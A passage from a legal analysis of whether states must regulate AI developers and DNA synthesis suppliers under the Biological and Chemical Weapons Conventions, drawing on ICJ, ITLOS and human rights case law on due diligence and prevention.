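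The Court has since moved away from its 2007 position. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, published two weeks after the Myanmar judgment, reports that the Court now recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. A government that ignores a serious warning can therefore no longer count on the 2007 judgment to protect it if nothing happens. It could still try to limit this development, since genocide had taken place in Myanmar and Article 14(3) is still the Commission's general rule for other treaties.

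Article IV of the BWC also covers acquisition, so the relevant event comes well before an attack. Even under the 2007 rule, a state could be in breach once a group like Aum Shinrikyo obtained a pathogen to use as a weapon.

### Missing laws

There is also an argument that Article 14(3) does not apply to much of what the weapons treaties require. Article I of the Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide without mentioning measures, whereas BWC Article IV requires them to "take" necessary measures and CWC Article VII to "adopt" them. The government itself passes a law or sets up an inspectorate, and another state can check whether it has. On this argument, a state without the necessary measures is in breach as soon as it has had a fair chance to adopt them, even if nobody has tried to make a weapon.

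The argument is very strong for criminal law, since the CWC names penal legislation. Article VII(5) also requires each party to inform the OPCW of the laws and other measures it has adopted, which would make little sense if the duty to adopt them arose only after an attack. The ICJ took a similar view of the UN Convention against Torture in a 2012 judgment between Belgium and Senegal, saying that a state must make torture a crime as soon as that treaty binds it, partly because such a law helps prevent torture.

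BWC Article IV is more open to dispute because it names no particular law. A government could argue that measures are only a means to an end, so Article IV as a whole is a duty to prevent an event. The Srebrenica case gives this argument some support. The 1993 order required Serbia to "take all measures within its power to prevent" genocide, which is close to the wording of Article IV, and the International Court of Justice found a breach of that part of the order only in respect of the massacre. However, the order dealt with a wartime emergency, and the Court was not considering whether Serbia lacked a law it should have had in peacetime. The Court also said that the content of a duty to prevent varies with each treaty's wording, which leaves room for a different answer under the BWC.

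Treaty oversight bodies raise missing laws with states even when no incident has occurred. The UN Committee against Torture regularly criticises states that have no specific offence of torture. In 2003 the CWC's parties agreed on an action plan that called on parties without implementing laws to enact them by November 2005. The plan treated the laws as already due, but it relied on advice and technical help and did not single out any state as a violator. The BWC has no comparable body, although its parties have agreed to exchange information about their legislation each year. Practice under these treaties is good evidence that a missing law is already a failure, but weaker evidence that governments regard the failure as a breach with legal consequences, since they usually respond with reminders and offers of help.

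The argument is therefore strongest against a state that has done almost nothing. A state with a criminal statute and laboratory controls, but no rules for AI developers, has taken some measures. To show a breach before any weapon exists, another state would have to prove that rules for AI developers are among the "necessary" measures.

### A government ignores a developer's warning

Suppose a company reports to its government in March that its newest model, already on sale to the public, gives serious help to people trying to make biological weapons. The ministry files the report, asks no questions and tells nobody.

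The government has actual knowledge, so nobody needs to infer what it knew from lookout posts. It could still argue that it knew only about a capability, whereas Milošević knew that a particular army was closing in on a particular town. This is its best argument, but it is weaker if the company reported test results showing that a model anyone can buy gives serious help. Such a report describes a serious risk even though the company cannot name a plotter. The argument is stronger if the company raised a rating as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model would help a novice, though the government would still have a reason to investigate.

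The government also has the capacity to act, since the company is on its territory. It could ask for the test results, press for tighter safeguards or seek an order suspending access. The 2007 judgment does not support a defence that no domestic statute gave it such a power, because the legal limits the Court mentioned were those of international law. The ministry made no effort to act. If it had consulted experts and reasonably concluded that the safeguards were adequate, a court would be unlikely to call that a manifest failure, even if the conclusion proved wrong.

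The result then depends on what happens after March.

| What happens | Duty to prevent, on the 2007 rule | Duty to take measures | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misuses the model | No breach | Breach if the state had no workable means of acting on such a report | None |
| A customer in the country obtains a pathogen as a weapon, but police stop the attack | Breach once the customer acquires it | As above | Unlikely, unless another state suffered some loss |
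| The customer carries out an attack that harms another state | Breach, from the acquisition onwards | As above | Only if action after the warning would have averted the harm |

If nobody misuses the model, the ignored report matters mainly as evidence of whether the state had the necessary measures in place. If no official had the job of assessing it or the power to respond, the state lacked a necessary measure in March and had lacked it before the report arrived. If the state had a good licensing law and one official neglected to apply it, a breach is harder to establish, because the measure existed and the lapse did no harm. If the Court's new approach in the Myanmar case extends to the BWC, it would make the greatest difference in that last situation, because the serious risk itself could be enough to establish a breach.

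An attack would make the breach much clearer. The government might argue that the customer would have succeeded anyway with another model, but that is no defence to the breach if restrictions might still have contributed to preventing the attack. It could be a defence if identical help was freely available everywhere, since restricting this model would then have contributed nothing.

The injured state would have difficulty obtaining compensation. It might have records of the customer's conversations, which could show how much the customer relied on the model. But the state would still have to prove that the government could have acted in time and that the customer would not have found the same help elsewhere. Without that proof, it could expect a declaration instead of compensation, as in Bosnia's case.

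The example also assumes that the customer is in the same country as the company. If the customer makes the weapon abroad, the company's home state can argue that Article IV does not apply, because the development took place outside its territory, jurisdiction and control. The injured state would then have to rely on the general duty not to harm other states.

### From genocide to arms control

The main objection to using the 2007 judgment this way is in the judgment itself. The International Court of Justice said that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent, and that what such a duty requires depends partly on the nature of the acts to be prevented. Genocide is one of the gravest crimes in international law, and Serbia was supporting an army at war. A government supervising a software company with millions of lawful customers could fairly argue that the law expects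 less of it.

The main elements of the judgment, however, came from outside the law of genocide. *Corfu Channel*, a shipping case, already required both knowledge and an opportunity to act. Oyarzábal traces reasonableness, state control, good government and foreseeability to due diligence cases of the late nineteenth century. But he also warns against applying rules to other fields when they are too closely tied to one. He notes that the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, gave up its study of due diligence because it lacked a method that worked across fields.

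The tests of knowledge, capacity and reasonable effort are general enough to apply to BWC Article IV. The requirement of a "manifest" failure is less certain to apply. So is the idea that influence abroad can create a duty, because Article IV has its own territorial limits. A government that dismisses the judgment as a special ruling on genocide also weakens its own position on timing, because it could still cite Article 14(3) but not the Court's decision to apply that article to a treaty on preventing crimes.

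Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence is itself a binding duty. *The Legal Character of Due Diligence* (Samuel, 2022) distinguishes a standard, which helps to interpret other obligations, from an obligation that a state can breach. The BWC can be applied without settling this question, because Article IV already imposes an obligation and due diligence is needed only as the standard for judging how well a state has performed it.

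The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in 2026. The United Nations' *Analytical Guide to the Work of the International Law Commission* (2026) lists the topic as work in progress.

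## Seabed mining and climate change: how far states must regulate companies

Two advisory opinions give much more guidance on how closely a government must supervise a lawful business than the Srebrenica judgment, which concerned a state's influence over an army at war. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained what a state must do when it sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed. On 23 July 2025 the ICJ explained what states must do to protect the climate, including from private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and governments treat them as strong evidence of the law.

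### Sponsoring a mining company

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor such a company but worried about the bill if something went wrong. At its suggestion, the International Seabed Authority, which manages these minerals, asked for legal advice. The answer came in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion by the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. ("The Area" is the Convention's name for this part of the seabed.)

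The Convention gives a sponsoring state the "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct, meaning the state must make its best possible efforts. The French and Spanish texts supported this reading, because their verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, are closer to "watch over". The Chamber added that treaties often use "ensure" as a compromise between making a state liable for every violation by a company, which would be unreasonable, and relying only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state, which would be unsatisfactory.

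The sponsoring state must adopt laws and regulations that make the company's obligations enforceable, and administrative measures to secure compliance, which may include active supervision. These must stay in force for as long as the company's mining contract does, and the state should keep them under review. The state chooses the measures, but it must do so in good faith, and they must be "reasonably appropriate".

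The Chamber held that a sponsor could not rely on a contract with the company alone, because the Convention expressly requires laws and regulations. A contract may also be secret, so other states could not check whether the sponsor had done its duty, and only the company could enforce the contract against the sponsor.

States must take more care when the risk is higher. Prospecting for minerals is generally less dangerous than exploring a site, and exploring is less dangerous than mining it, so states must supervise mining most strictly. New scientific knowledge can also make previously adequate measures inadequate. If the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a state that ignores them breaches its duty of due diligence.

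Rich and poor sponsoring states have the same basic duties. The Chamber feared that companies from rich states would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter rules, which would encourage sponsors "of convenience".

The opinion's rules on liability were reassuring for Nauru. A sponsoring state is liable only for damage that resulted from its own failure to meet its duty, and the claimant must prove the link. If the state has taken appropriate measures, it owes nothing, even if the company causes damage and cannot pay. The Chamber accepted that some victims might go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund for them.

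The opinion interprets only one treaty, but the CWC contains very similar wording. The law of the sea requires sponsors to take "all measures necessary to ensure" compliance, and CWC Article VI(2) requires states to "adopt the necessary measures to ensure" that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. A tribunal would have good reason to read the two provisions alike. A government could object that states choose to sponsor mining companies but do not sponsor AI developers. The difference is real, but ITLOS also cited the Convention's article on marine pollution as an example of the same duty, and that article covers all activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the state sponsors them.

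### Pulp mills and prior assessment

Both advisory opinions rely on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a 2010 ICJ judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that separates the two countries, and a Finnish company had built one of them. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them vigilantly, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.

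The Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. Each state decides what the assessment covers but must complete it before the project goes ahead. Monitoring must continue afterwards, if necessary for the life of the project. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina as their river treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill unlawfully polluted the river.

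In 2015 the Court applied the same rule to a road that Costa Rica had built along its border with Nicaragua. It found that Costa Rica had broken international law by not assessing the risks before building, although Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. A state can therefore breach a duty to assess risks even if no harm has occurred, so other states would not have to wait for an epidemic before claiming a breach.

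### The climate opinion

The duty to prevent environmental harm began with a case about a private company's smelter at Trail, in Canada, which was damaging land across the border in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Lawyers call this principle the no-harm rule. In the climate proceedings, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate, even though many states and companies contribute to the damage and it may be hard to identify each state's share. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the rule covered only direct harm from one country to another, like the smelter's fumes.

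The Court then set out what due diligence involves. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and these must cover private operators as well as public ones. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. It should use readily available technology that reduces the risk. It must also take account of international standards, including some non-binding ones, and assess significant activities in advance. Sometimes it must notify and consult other states.

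More capable states must do more, so a state's duties grow as its economy and institutions develop. A state that lacks the means to obtain or act on scientific information may have an excuse for a particular failure, but it still has the duty.

The International Court of Justice called the due diligence standard for climate change "stringent" because the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left no serious doubt about the danger, and because the danger is urgent and affects every state. But Ridings (2025) points out that nobody has explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Ridings leads the International Law Commission's work on due diligence and made the point in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers.

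The passage most relevant to AI concerns private emitters. Some governments argued that a company's emissions are not attributable to the state. The International Court of Justice replied that this question does not arise, because the state answers for its own failure to regulate. A state may be responsible, for example, if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. The Court said that fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences may also form part of this failure. The wrongful act is the state's breach of its duty, and the emissions themselves need not be unlawful.

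Every tonne of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels adds to climate change, whereas nearly all uses of an AI model are harmless and an attack depends on a criminal's decision. This difference makes it harder to prove that a state's failure caused a particular attack, but it does not remove the duty to regulate. The Court cited several authorities for its standard, including its 1980 judgment on the United States embassy in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from militants who had decided on their own to attack it.

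### A checklist for AI developers

The table lists the requirements and applies them to AI models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. No court has yet applied them to AI.

| What a careful state does | Main authority | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out how serious the danger is | International Court of Justice | A public body has the expertise to judge models and the power to obtain developers' test results |
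| Makes enforceable rules | ITLOS | A law lets the government require safeguards and penalise a company that refuses |
| Supervises the companies | *Pulp Mills* | Officials check that safeguards work and investigate incidents |
| Assesses major projects in advance | *Pulp Mills* | Testers examine the most capable models for weapons risks before release |
| Monitors them afterwards | *Pulp Mills* | The company reports misuse, and testers look again when it adds new abilities |
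| Acts on plausible evidence | ITLOS | The government can require temporary safeguards while test results are inconclusive |
| Keeps its measures up to date | ITLOS | The government regularly reviews which models the rules cover |
| Notifies and consults other states | International Court of Justice | The government warns others about a dangerous model that their residents can use |

The rule about enforceable laws matters for voluntary testing agreements with AI developers. A government could argue that such an agreement counts as one of the "necessary measures" required by BWC Article IV, which, unlike the law of the sea, does not expressly require "laws and regulations". But the Chamber's practical objections to contracts also apply to these agreements, since other states may never see the terms and could not enforce them.

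It is uncertain how strict the standard would be. A strict one can be defended because the International Court of Justice held that the required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of harm, and an epidemic could kill very large numbers of people. But the Court was considering climate change, a danger that science had established beyond dispute, and the evidence that AI models help people make weapons is much less settled.

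A sensible approach would require governments to do more to investigate the danger than to restrict the technology. Testing is a small burden compared with the harm it might reveal. A long ban on a useful model requires stronger evidence than a test does, because a ban could hold back medical research and the treaties protect peaceful development.

Assessment before release matters most for models with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Uruguay could have closed a mill that turned out to pollute the river, but a company that publishes its weights cannot recall every copy. Later monitoring may therefore reveal a danger that no one can stop. The mining opinion suggests a graduated system, with few requirements for ordinary models and the strictest review before a company takes an irreversible step.

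The Chamber's concern about sponsors of convenience also applies to AI, because a developer could move its headquarters or data centres to a country with no rules. That country would have the same basic duties under the weapons treaties as any other party, but might have nobody able to test the models. In discussing precaution, ITLOS noted that a state's scientific and technical capability in the relevant field is what counts, not simply its wealth. On that basis, states that already have expert AI testers must do the most. A less capable host could ask those states for help or require the company to submit to testing abroad.

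### Whether a general duty exists

The checklist describes how much care a state must take when it has a duty to prevent harm, but it does not prove that such a duty exists outside environmental law and particular treaties. An AI-assisted biological attack could harm people in many countries, but most lawyers would not call it environmental damage.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are somewhat broader. They cover harm to people and property, but only if a lawful activity causes it through its "physical consequences", as when fumes from a smelter drift across a border. An AI model's answer crosses the border as data and has no physical effect until someone acts on it, so these articles may not apply.

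A better basis is the rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against other states' rights. *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings's 2024 proposal for the Commission's project, traces due diligence further back, to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and the protection of foreigners. The best-known early case again involved a private company, a shipyard near Liverpool that built the *Alabama* during the American Civil War. The ship became a Confederate warship and attacked Union shipping. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had not used due diligence to stop it and to control other such ships, and awarded the United States $15.5 million.

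The case does not settle whether a general duty of due diligence exists, because the United States and Britain had written the standard into the treaty that set up the arbitration. Sceptics such as Neil McDonald, in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), argue from examples like this that states have no general obligation of due diligence and must exercise it only where a specific rule requires it. On this view, the climate opinion shows what one environmental rule requires and does not create a duty to regulate every dangerous industry.

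Ridings observes that many governments have used the *Corfu Channel* formula to explain how international law applies in cyberspace. But UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about the legal status of the duty, how much a state must know, and how serious the harm must be. This disagreement matters because a customary rule depends on what states generally do and accept as law.

The International Law Commission's project is an attempt to resolve the question. As special rapporteur, Ridings drafts proposals for the other members to debate. Her first report, document A/CN.4/792, is dated 4 March 2026. According to the Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, the report reviews the history and existing materials, identifies issues for study and discusses what form the final text might take. According to UNIDIR, the report also acknowledges that the legal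 character of due diligence is uncertain and proposes to identify elements common to different fields.

The Commission debated the report in July 2026. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early for a firm position on whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the foundation, the prevention of environmental damage as one application of it, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. This is a promising way to reconcile the two sides, because McDonald could be right that due diligence is only a standard and a state might still have a general duty not to allow serious harm to others from its territory.

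Oyarzábal recalls that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a due diligence duty that extends beyond environmental harm. The Court did not need to decide whether they were right. In a lecture on the opinion, Ridings asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other rules.

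The *Corfu Channel* rule is well supported when a government knows of a specific danger and does nothing. If a ministry learns that a group on its territory is using an AI model to prepare an attack on another country, it can hardly claim that international law lets it ignore the plot. Support is weaker for a general duty to regulate an industry before any such plot appears. *Corfu Channel* requires a state to act on what it knows, and the more elaborate duties to assess, license and monitor come mainly from environmental law and the law of the sea.

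### What this means for the weapons treaties

If a general duty exists, the weapons treaties matter less. The duty would bind states that have not joined the BWC. It could also fill the gap in Article IV where a customer abroad uses a company's model to make a weapon. The duty would concern the use of a state's territory to cause harm abroad, so the company's home state could not rely so easily on Article IV's territorial limits. That state could still dispute whether providing software counts as such a use.

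If there is no general duty, a state would have to regulate AI developers only as far as the treaty clauses, Resolution 1540 or some other specific rule required. The argument for a duty to regulate them would then depend mostly on the words "necessary measures", and the territorial limits of Article IV would matter a great deal.

Environmental law may still help to interpret "necessary measures" in Article IV. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must consider other rules that apply between the parties, and ITLOS referred to this requirement when it discussed the growing role of precaution. A tribunal could therefore consider the duties of assessment and monitoring when deciding what "necessary measures" include, but it could not use them to extend Article IV to places the article does not cover.

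The BWC does not displace states' general duty to prevent harm in its field, though a government might argue that it does because it is a specialised treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument that states made about the climate treaties. A special rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or the parties evidently meant to exclude the general rule. Nothing in Article IV is inconsistent with the general duty, and the parties have never indicated that joining the BWC would reduce their other obligations.

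### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, without relying on the weapons treaties. Their concern is human extinction, and they begin with experts' warnings that advanced AI might cause it, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could lead to a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, but few experts would put it at zero.

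Druzin and colleagues next invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and now covers any existential threat to humanity. The right to life in human rights law obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this right and the precautionary principle together require states to act against the possible threat from AI.

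International courts have endorsed precaution less strongly. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The International Court of Justice wrote in 2025 that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in deciding how much care to take. Both were discussing environmental harm. The formula they used, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, also refers to "cost-effective measures", so it does not justify every possible restriction.

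A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Both courts treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that already has a duty to prevent some harm cannot wait for certainty before acting. The difficulty is showing that the state has such a duty, and the right to life is a serious candidate for its source.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the right to life to dangerous activities in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities about two years earlier. The court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, safety and supervision of such activities, with rules suited to the level of risk. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that the right to life also requires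 states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats by private persons and companies. The committee included corporate activities in a state's territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.

These authorities support a duty to regulate AI where the threat to life is foreseeable. They give less support to a duty based on any risk above zero, which would cover almost every powerful technology. In Istanbul, experts had identified a particular rubbish tip and explained how it might explode. The path from today's AI models to human extinction is much more disputed, even if the possible harm is far greater.

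The argument also applies less strongly to the two countries where it would matter most. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but has long maintained that its obligations apply only to people who are both within US territory and subject to US jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, but its general comments are not binding.

The reasoning of Druzin and colleagues is considerably stronger for biological weapons than for extinction. The threat is more specific, and some developers have already identified it in their own models. BWC Article IV also imposes a duty to prevent, so precaution is needed only to decide when the state must act. A government with plausible test results would then have to investigate, and perhaps require temporary safeguards, before anyone had proved that a model could help a novice make a weapon.

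Unlike the weapons treaties, human rights law sometimes allows private people to bring a case. In 2024 an association of older Swiss women persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to regulate greenhouse gases adequately. The court set strict conditions for such claims. A similar group might challenge a European government that had no rules for dangerous AI models, but it could not sue the United States or China in that court, since neither is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

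## DNA synthesis screening: a new technology brought under Article IV

Lawyers have already asked whether Article IV obliges states to regulate private companies that make DNA to order. Like AI developers, these companies sell a general-purpose tool. The BWC doesn't mention them, and nearly all of their customers do legitimate work, but a few orders could help someone build a pathogen. They are the closest precedent for AI developers, and some governments have begun to regulate them.

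A customer sends a synthesis company a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the company makes and ships the matching molecule. This may be DNA or its chemical relative RNA (both nucleic acids). Laboratories use these molecules to develop vaccines, medicines and industrial microbes. Scientists have also used them to rebuild dangerous viruses, including polio and the 1918 influenza strain, so natural samples are no longer the only source of such viruses.

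### How screening works

Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, describes suppliers as gatekeepers because they receive the orders and decide whether to fill them. To screen an order, the supplier compares its sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into who the customer is and what the DNA is for. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but should ask for evidence of a legitimate use only when an order includes a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone construct a dangerous agent.

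Berman describes two orders that show the need for these checks. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a private address, and in 2024 researchers at MIT demonstrated how easily a customer could buy pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

Suppliers began screening voluntarily. Two industry groups published codes in 2009. One of them, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), now has 34 members in nine countries, though some do not make DNA. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, followed in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries do not have to adopt it.

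### From "method of production" to national controls

Alexanian and colleagues argue that the BWC obliges states to control synthetic DNA. Their argument starts with Article I, which covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus assembled from mail-order DNA has the same status as one from a sick animal. The Review Conferences have confirmed this, and according to a 2022 compilation of their understandings, the article also covers the components of agents and synthetic versions of toxins. Alexanian and colleagues add that international law is neutral between technologies. For example, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, including those invented after the rules developed.

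Synthetic DNA is now one way to acquire what Article I bans, and national controls that cover only natural samples would leave that way open. Alexanian and colleagues therefore conclude that the duty of prevention in Article IV requires controls on synthetic DNA too. They recommend screening as the best form of control.

The argument that states need some control over synthetic DNA is convincing. Article I plainly covers synthetic pathogens, and a state that guards its pathogen collections but ignores DNA suppliers has not done much to prevent people from acquiring those same pathogens. The argument that this control must include screening is weaker, because a state might instead license the laboratories that use synthetic DNA or require a permit for particular sequences. Alexanian and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the obligation goes. They write in one place that states are "obliged"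 to adopt controls that cover synthetic DNA, and in another only that such controls are "consistent with" states' obligations. They also want the next Review Conference to agree explicitly that screening is consistent with the BWC, which is less than they could ask for if the treaty already required it.

In the separate article, Berman, one of the four co-authors, takes the firmer position that states already have a legal duty to adopt measures against the misuse of synthetic DNA, even though the treaties do not mention synthetic DNA. But Berman also calls a new binding agreement on screening essential, which suggests that the existing duty is too general to ensure that every state requires screening.

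### What states control at present

Alexanian and colleagues reviewed national laws to find out how states understand their duties. Every state where they knew of DNA synthesis companies includes genetic material in its export controls. They list ten countries, including China, India, Japan and the United States, as well as the whole European Union. According to a 2022 review of Resolution 1540, 40% of UN members have export control lists for biological materials. Alexanian and colleagues infer that up to 40% of the BWC's parties may control exports of synthetic DNA, and accept that this is not a majority.

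Controls on sales within a country are much rarer. Alexanian and colleagues identify six countries whose domestic lists include synthetic DNA: Denmark, France, Hungary, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, for instance, requires permission to produce or transport listed pathogens, and since 2023 its list has included longer stretches of viral DNA. In eight other countries, including Canada, Germany and Switzerland, the legal definitions seem broad enough to cover synthetic DNA, but the accompanying lists omit it. Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea list whole pathogens but do not explicitly include synthetic DNA.

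A supplier can obey any of these lists only if it checks what its customers order, so the lists lead indirectly to some screening. Alexanian and colleagues call the gap between export and domestic controls unjustified, because people can misuse DNA on either side of a border. The gap also weakens their evidence about Article IV. Smith and colleagues link export controls to Article III, the ban on transfers, and laboratory oversight to Articles I and IV. By that division, export controls, which are common, are mainly evidence about Article III, while the domestic controls that bear most directly on Article IV are rare.

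### The rules in late 2026

The United States made the largest recent change. A 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR at the US health department. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements.

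Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

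The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. This is a serious gap under Article IV, because a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo would not need a federal grant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts lawful research without federal funding at an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that they are not required to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market.

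Experts had mixed reactions to the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get funding for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but that some of its key terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only within the United States and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

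*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the American rules with those elsewhere as of about March 2026. The United Kingdom has relied on guidance since October 2024. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For DNA from some regulated organisms, it also tells suppliers to ask for proof that the customer may legally have it. The guidance is voluntary, so suppliers can ignore it without penalty.

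The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen.

| Place | Rules on screening orders | Are they binding? | Other binding controls on synthetic DNA |
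|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Only on recipients of federal life sciences funding and suppliers that want to sell to them | Export controls; domestic rules on DNA that can produce certain viruses or toxins |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | No | Export controls; a duty to notify the government before keeping or using DNA from listed pathogens |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Not yet | Export controls; domestic rules in some member states |
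| China | None at national level | No | Export controls |

None of the four therefore had a binding rule in force that required every supplier to screen every order.

### Whether practice shows a duty or only a permission

Practice counts under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention only if it establishes the parties' agreement, which is a demanding test. In a 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the ICJ refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as such an agreement where Japan had not supported them. Controls in up to 40% of the BWC's parties fall well short of showing that all of them agree, even if silence can sometimes count as acceptance.

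A government may restrict pathogens to protect laboratory workers, join a trading arrangement or reassure an ally, and none of these reasons shows that it believes Article IV requires the restriction. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that some domestic lists originated in concerns about worker safety. The United States adopted its new policy under a domestic executive order, and a later president can revise it.

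States' statements at BWC meetings are more revealing, but they differ. In 2011 the United Kingdom described screening as relevant to implementing Article IV. The same year Germany described the industry's screening codes and concluded that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter people seeking biological weapons. In 2012 the parties agreed by consensus to support the benefits of gene synthesis while ensuring that its use was "fully consistent with the peaceful object and purpose of the Convention", but they named no particular measure. In 2018 the United States warned that controls on existing pathogens might be insufficient and called for international discussion.

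Alexanian and colleagues suggest that the wide support for screening among governments, companies and scientists may reflect state practice. Support from companies and scientists may show that a measure works, but only states can establish agreement on what a treaty means. This evidence probably belongs under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, which allows an interpreter to consider less uniform practice as a supplementary aid. Used that way, the evidence clearly shows that Article IV permits screening and gives some support to the view that the article requires controls on synthetic DNA. It does not show that every state must make screening compulsory.

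The practice has more weight as evidence of due diligence, which under the ICJ's climate opinion includes using available technology and following international standards. Companies have screened orders since at least 2009, there is now an ISO standard, and the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers a free screening tool. A government with DNA suppliers on its territory can therefore no longer argue that it had no practical way to supervise them. If it lacks any effective control over dangerous orders, it is probably in breach of Article IV, but it could still defend an alternative to screening that worked.

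A country without suppliers of synthetic DNA would need different measures, perhaps controls on imports and on the laboratories that receive the DNA. Foreign rules may give it some protection. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, so suppliers in many countries have a commercial reason to meet American standards. But a government that relies on this should at least find out whether its own laboratories' suppliers meet those standards.

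### The objection from peaceful science

BWC Article X protects economic development and gives the parties a right to exchange biological materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but compulsory screening could delay scientists' research or deny them supplies. At a BWC meeting in 2015, Iran insisted that new technology must not become a "pretext" for trade restrictions. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents 127 of the parties, took a more balanced position in a working paper, accepting a need to regulate synthetic biology provided that regulation does not hamper legitimate science.

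Alexanian and colleagues discuss a more technical version of the objection, which they call "minimalist". Article I bans only agents that have no peaceful justification. On this reading, a piece of DNA with any peaceful use, however minor, is not a biological weapon, so Article IV would not apply to it and Article X would require states to promote access to it. Since almost every sequence interests some vaccine researcher, hardly any controls would remain.

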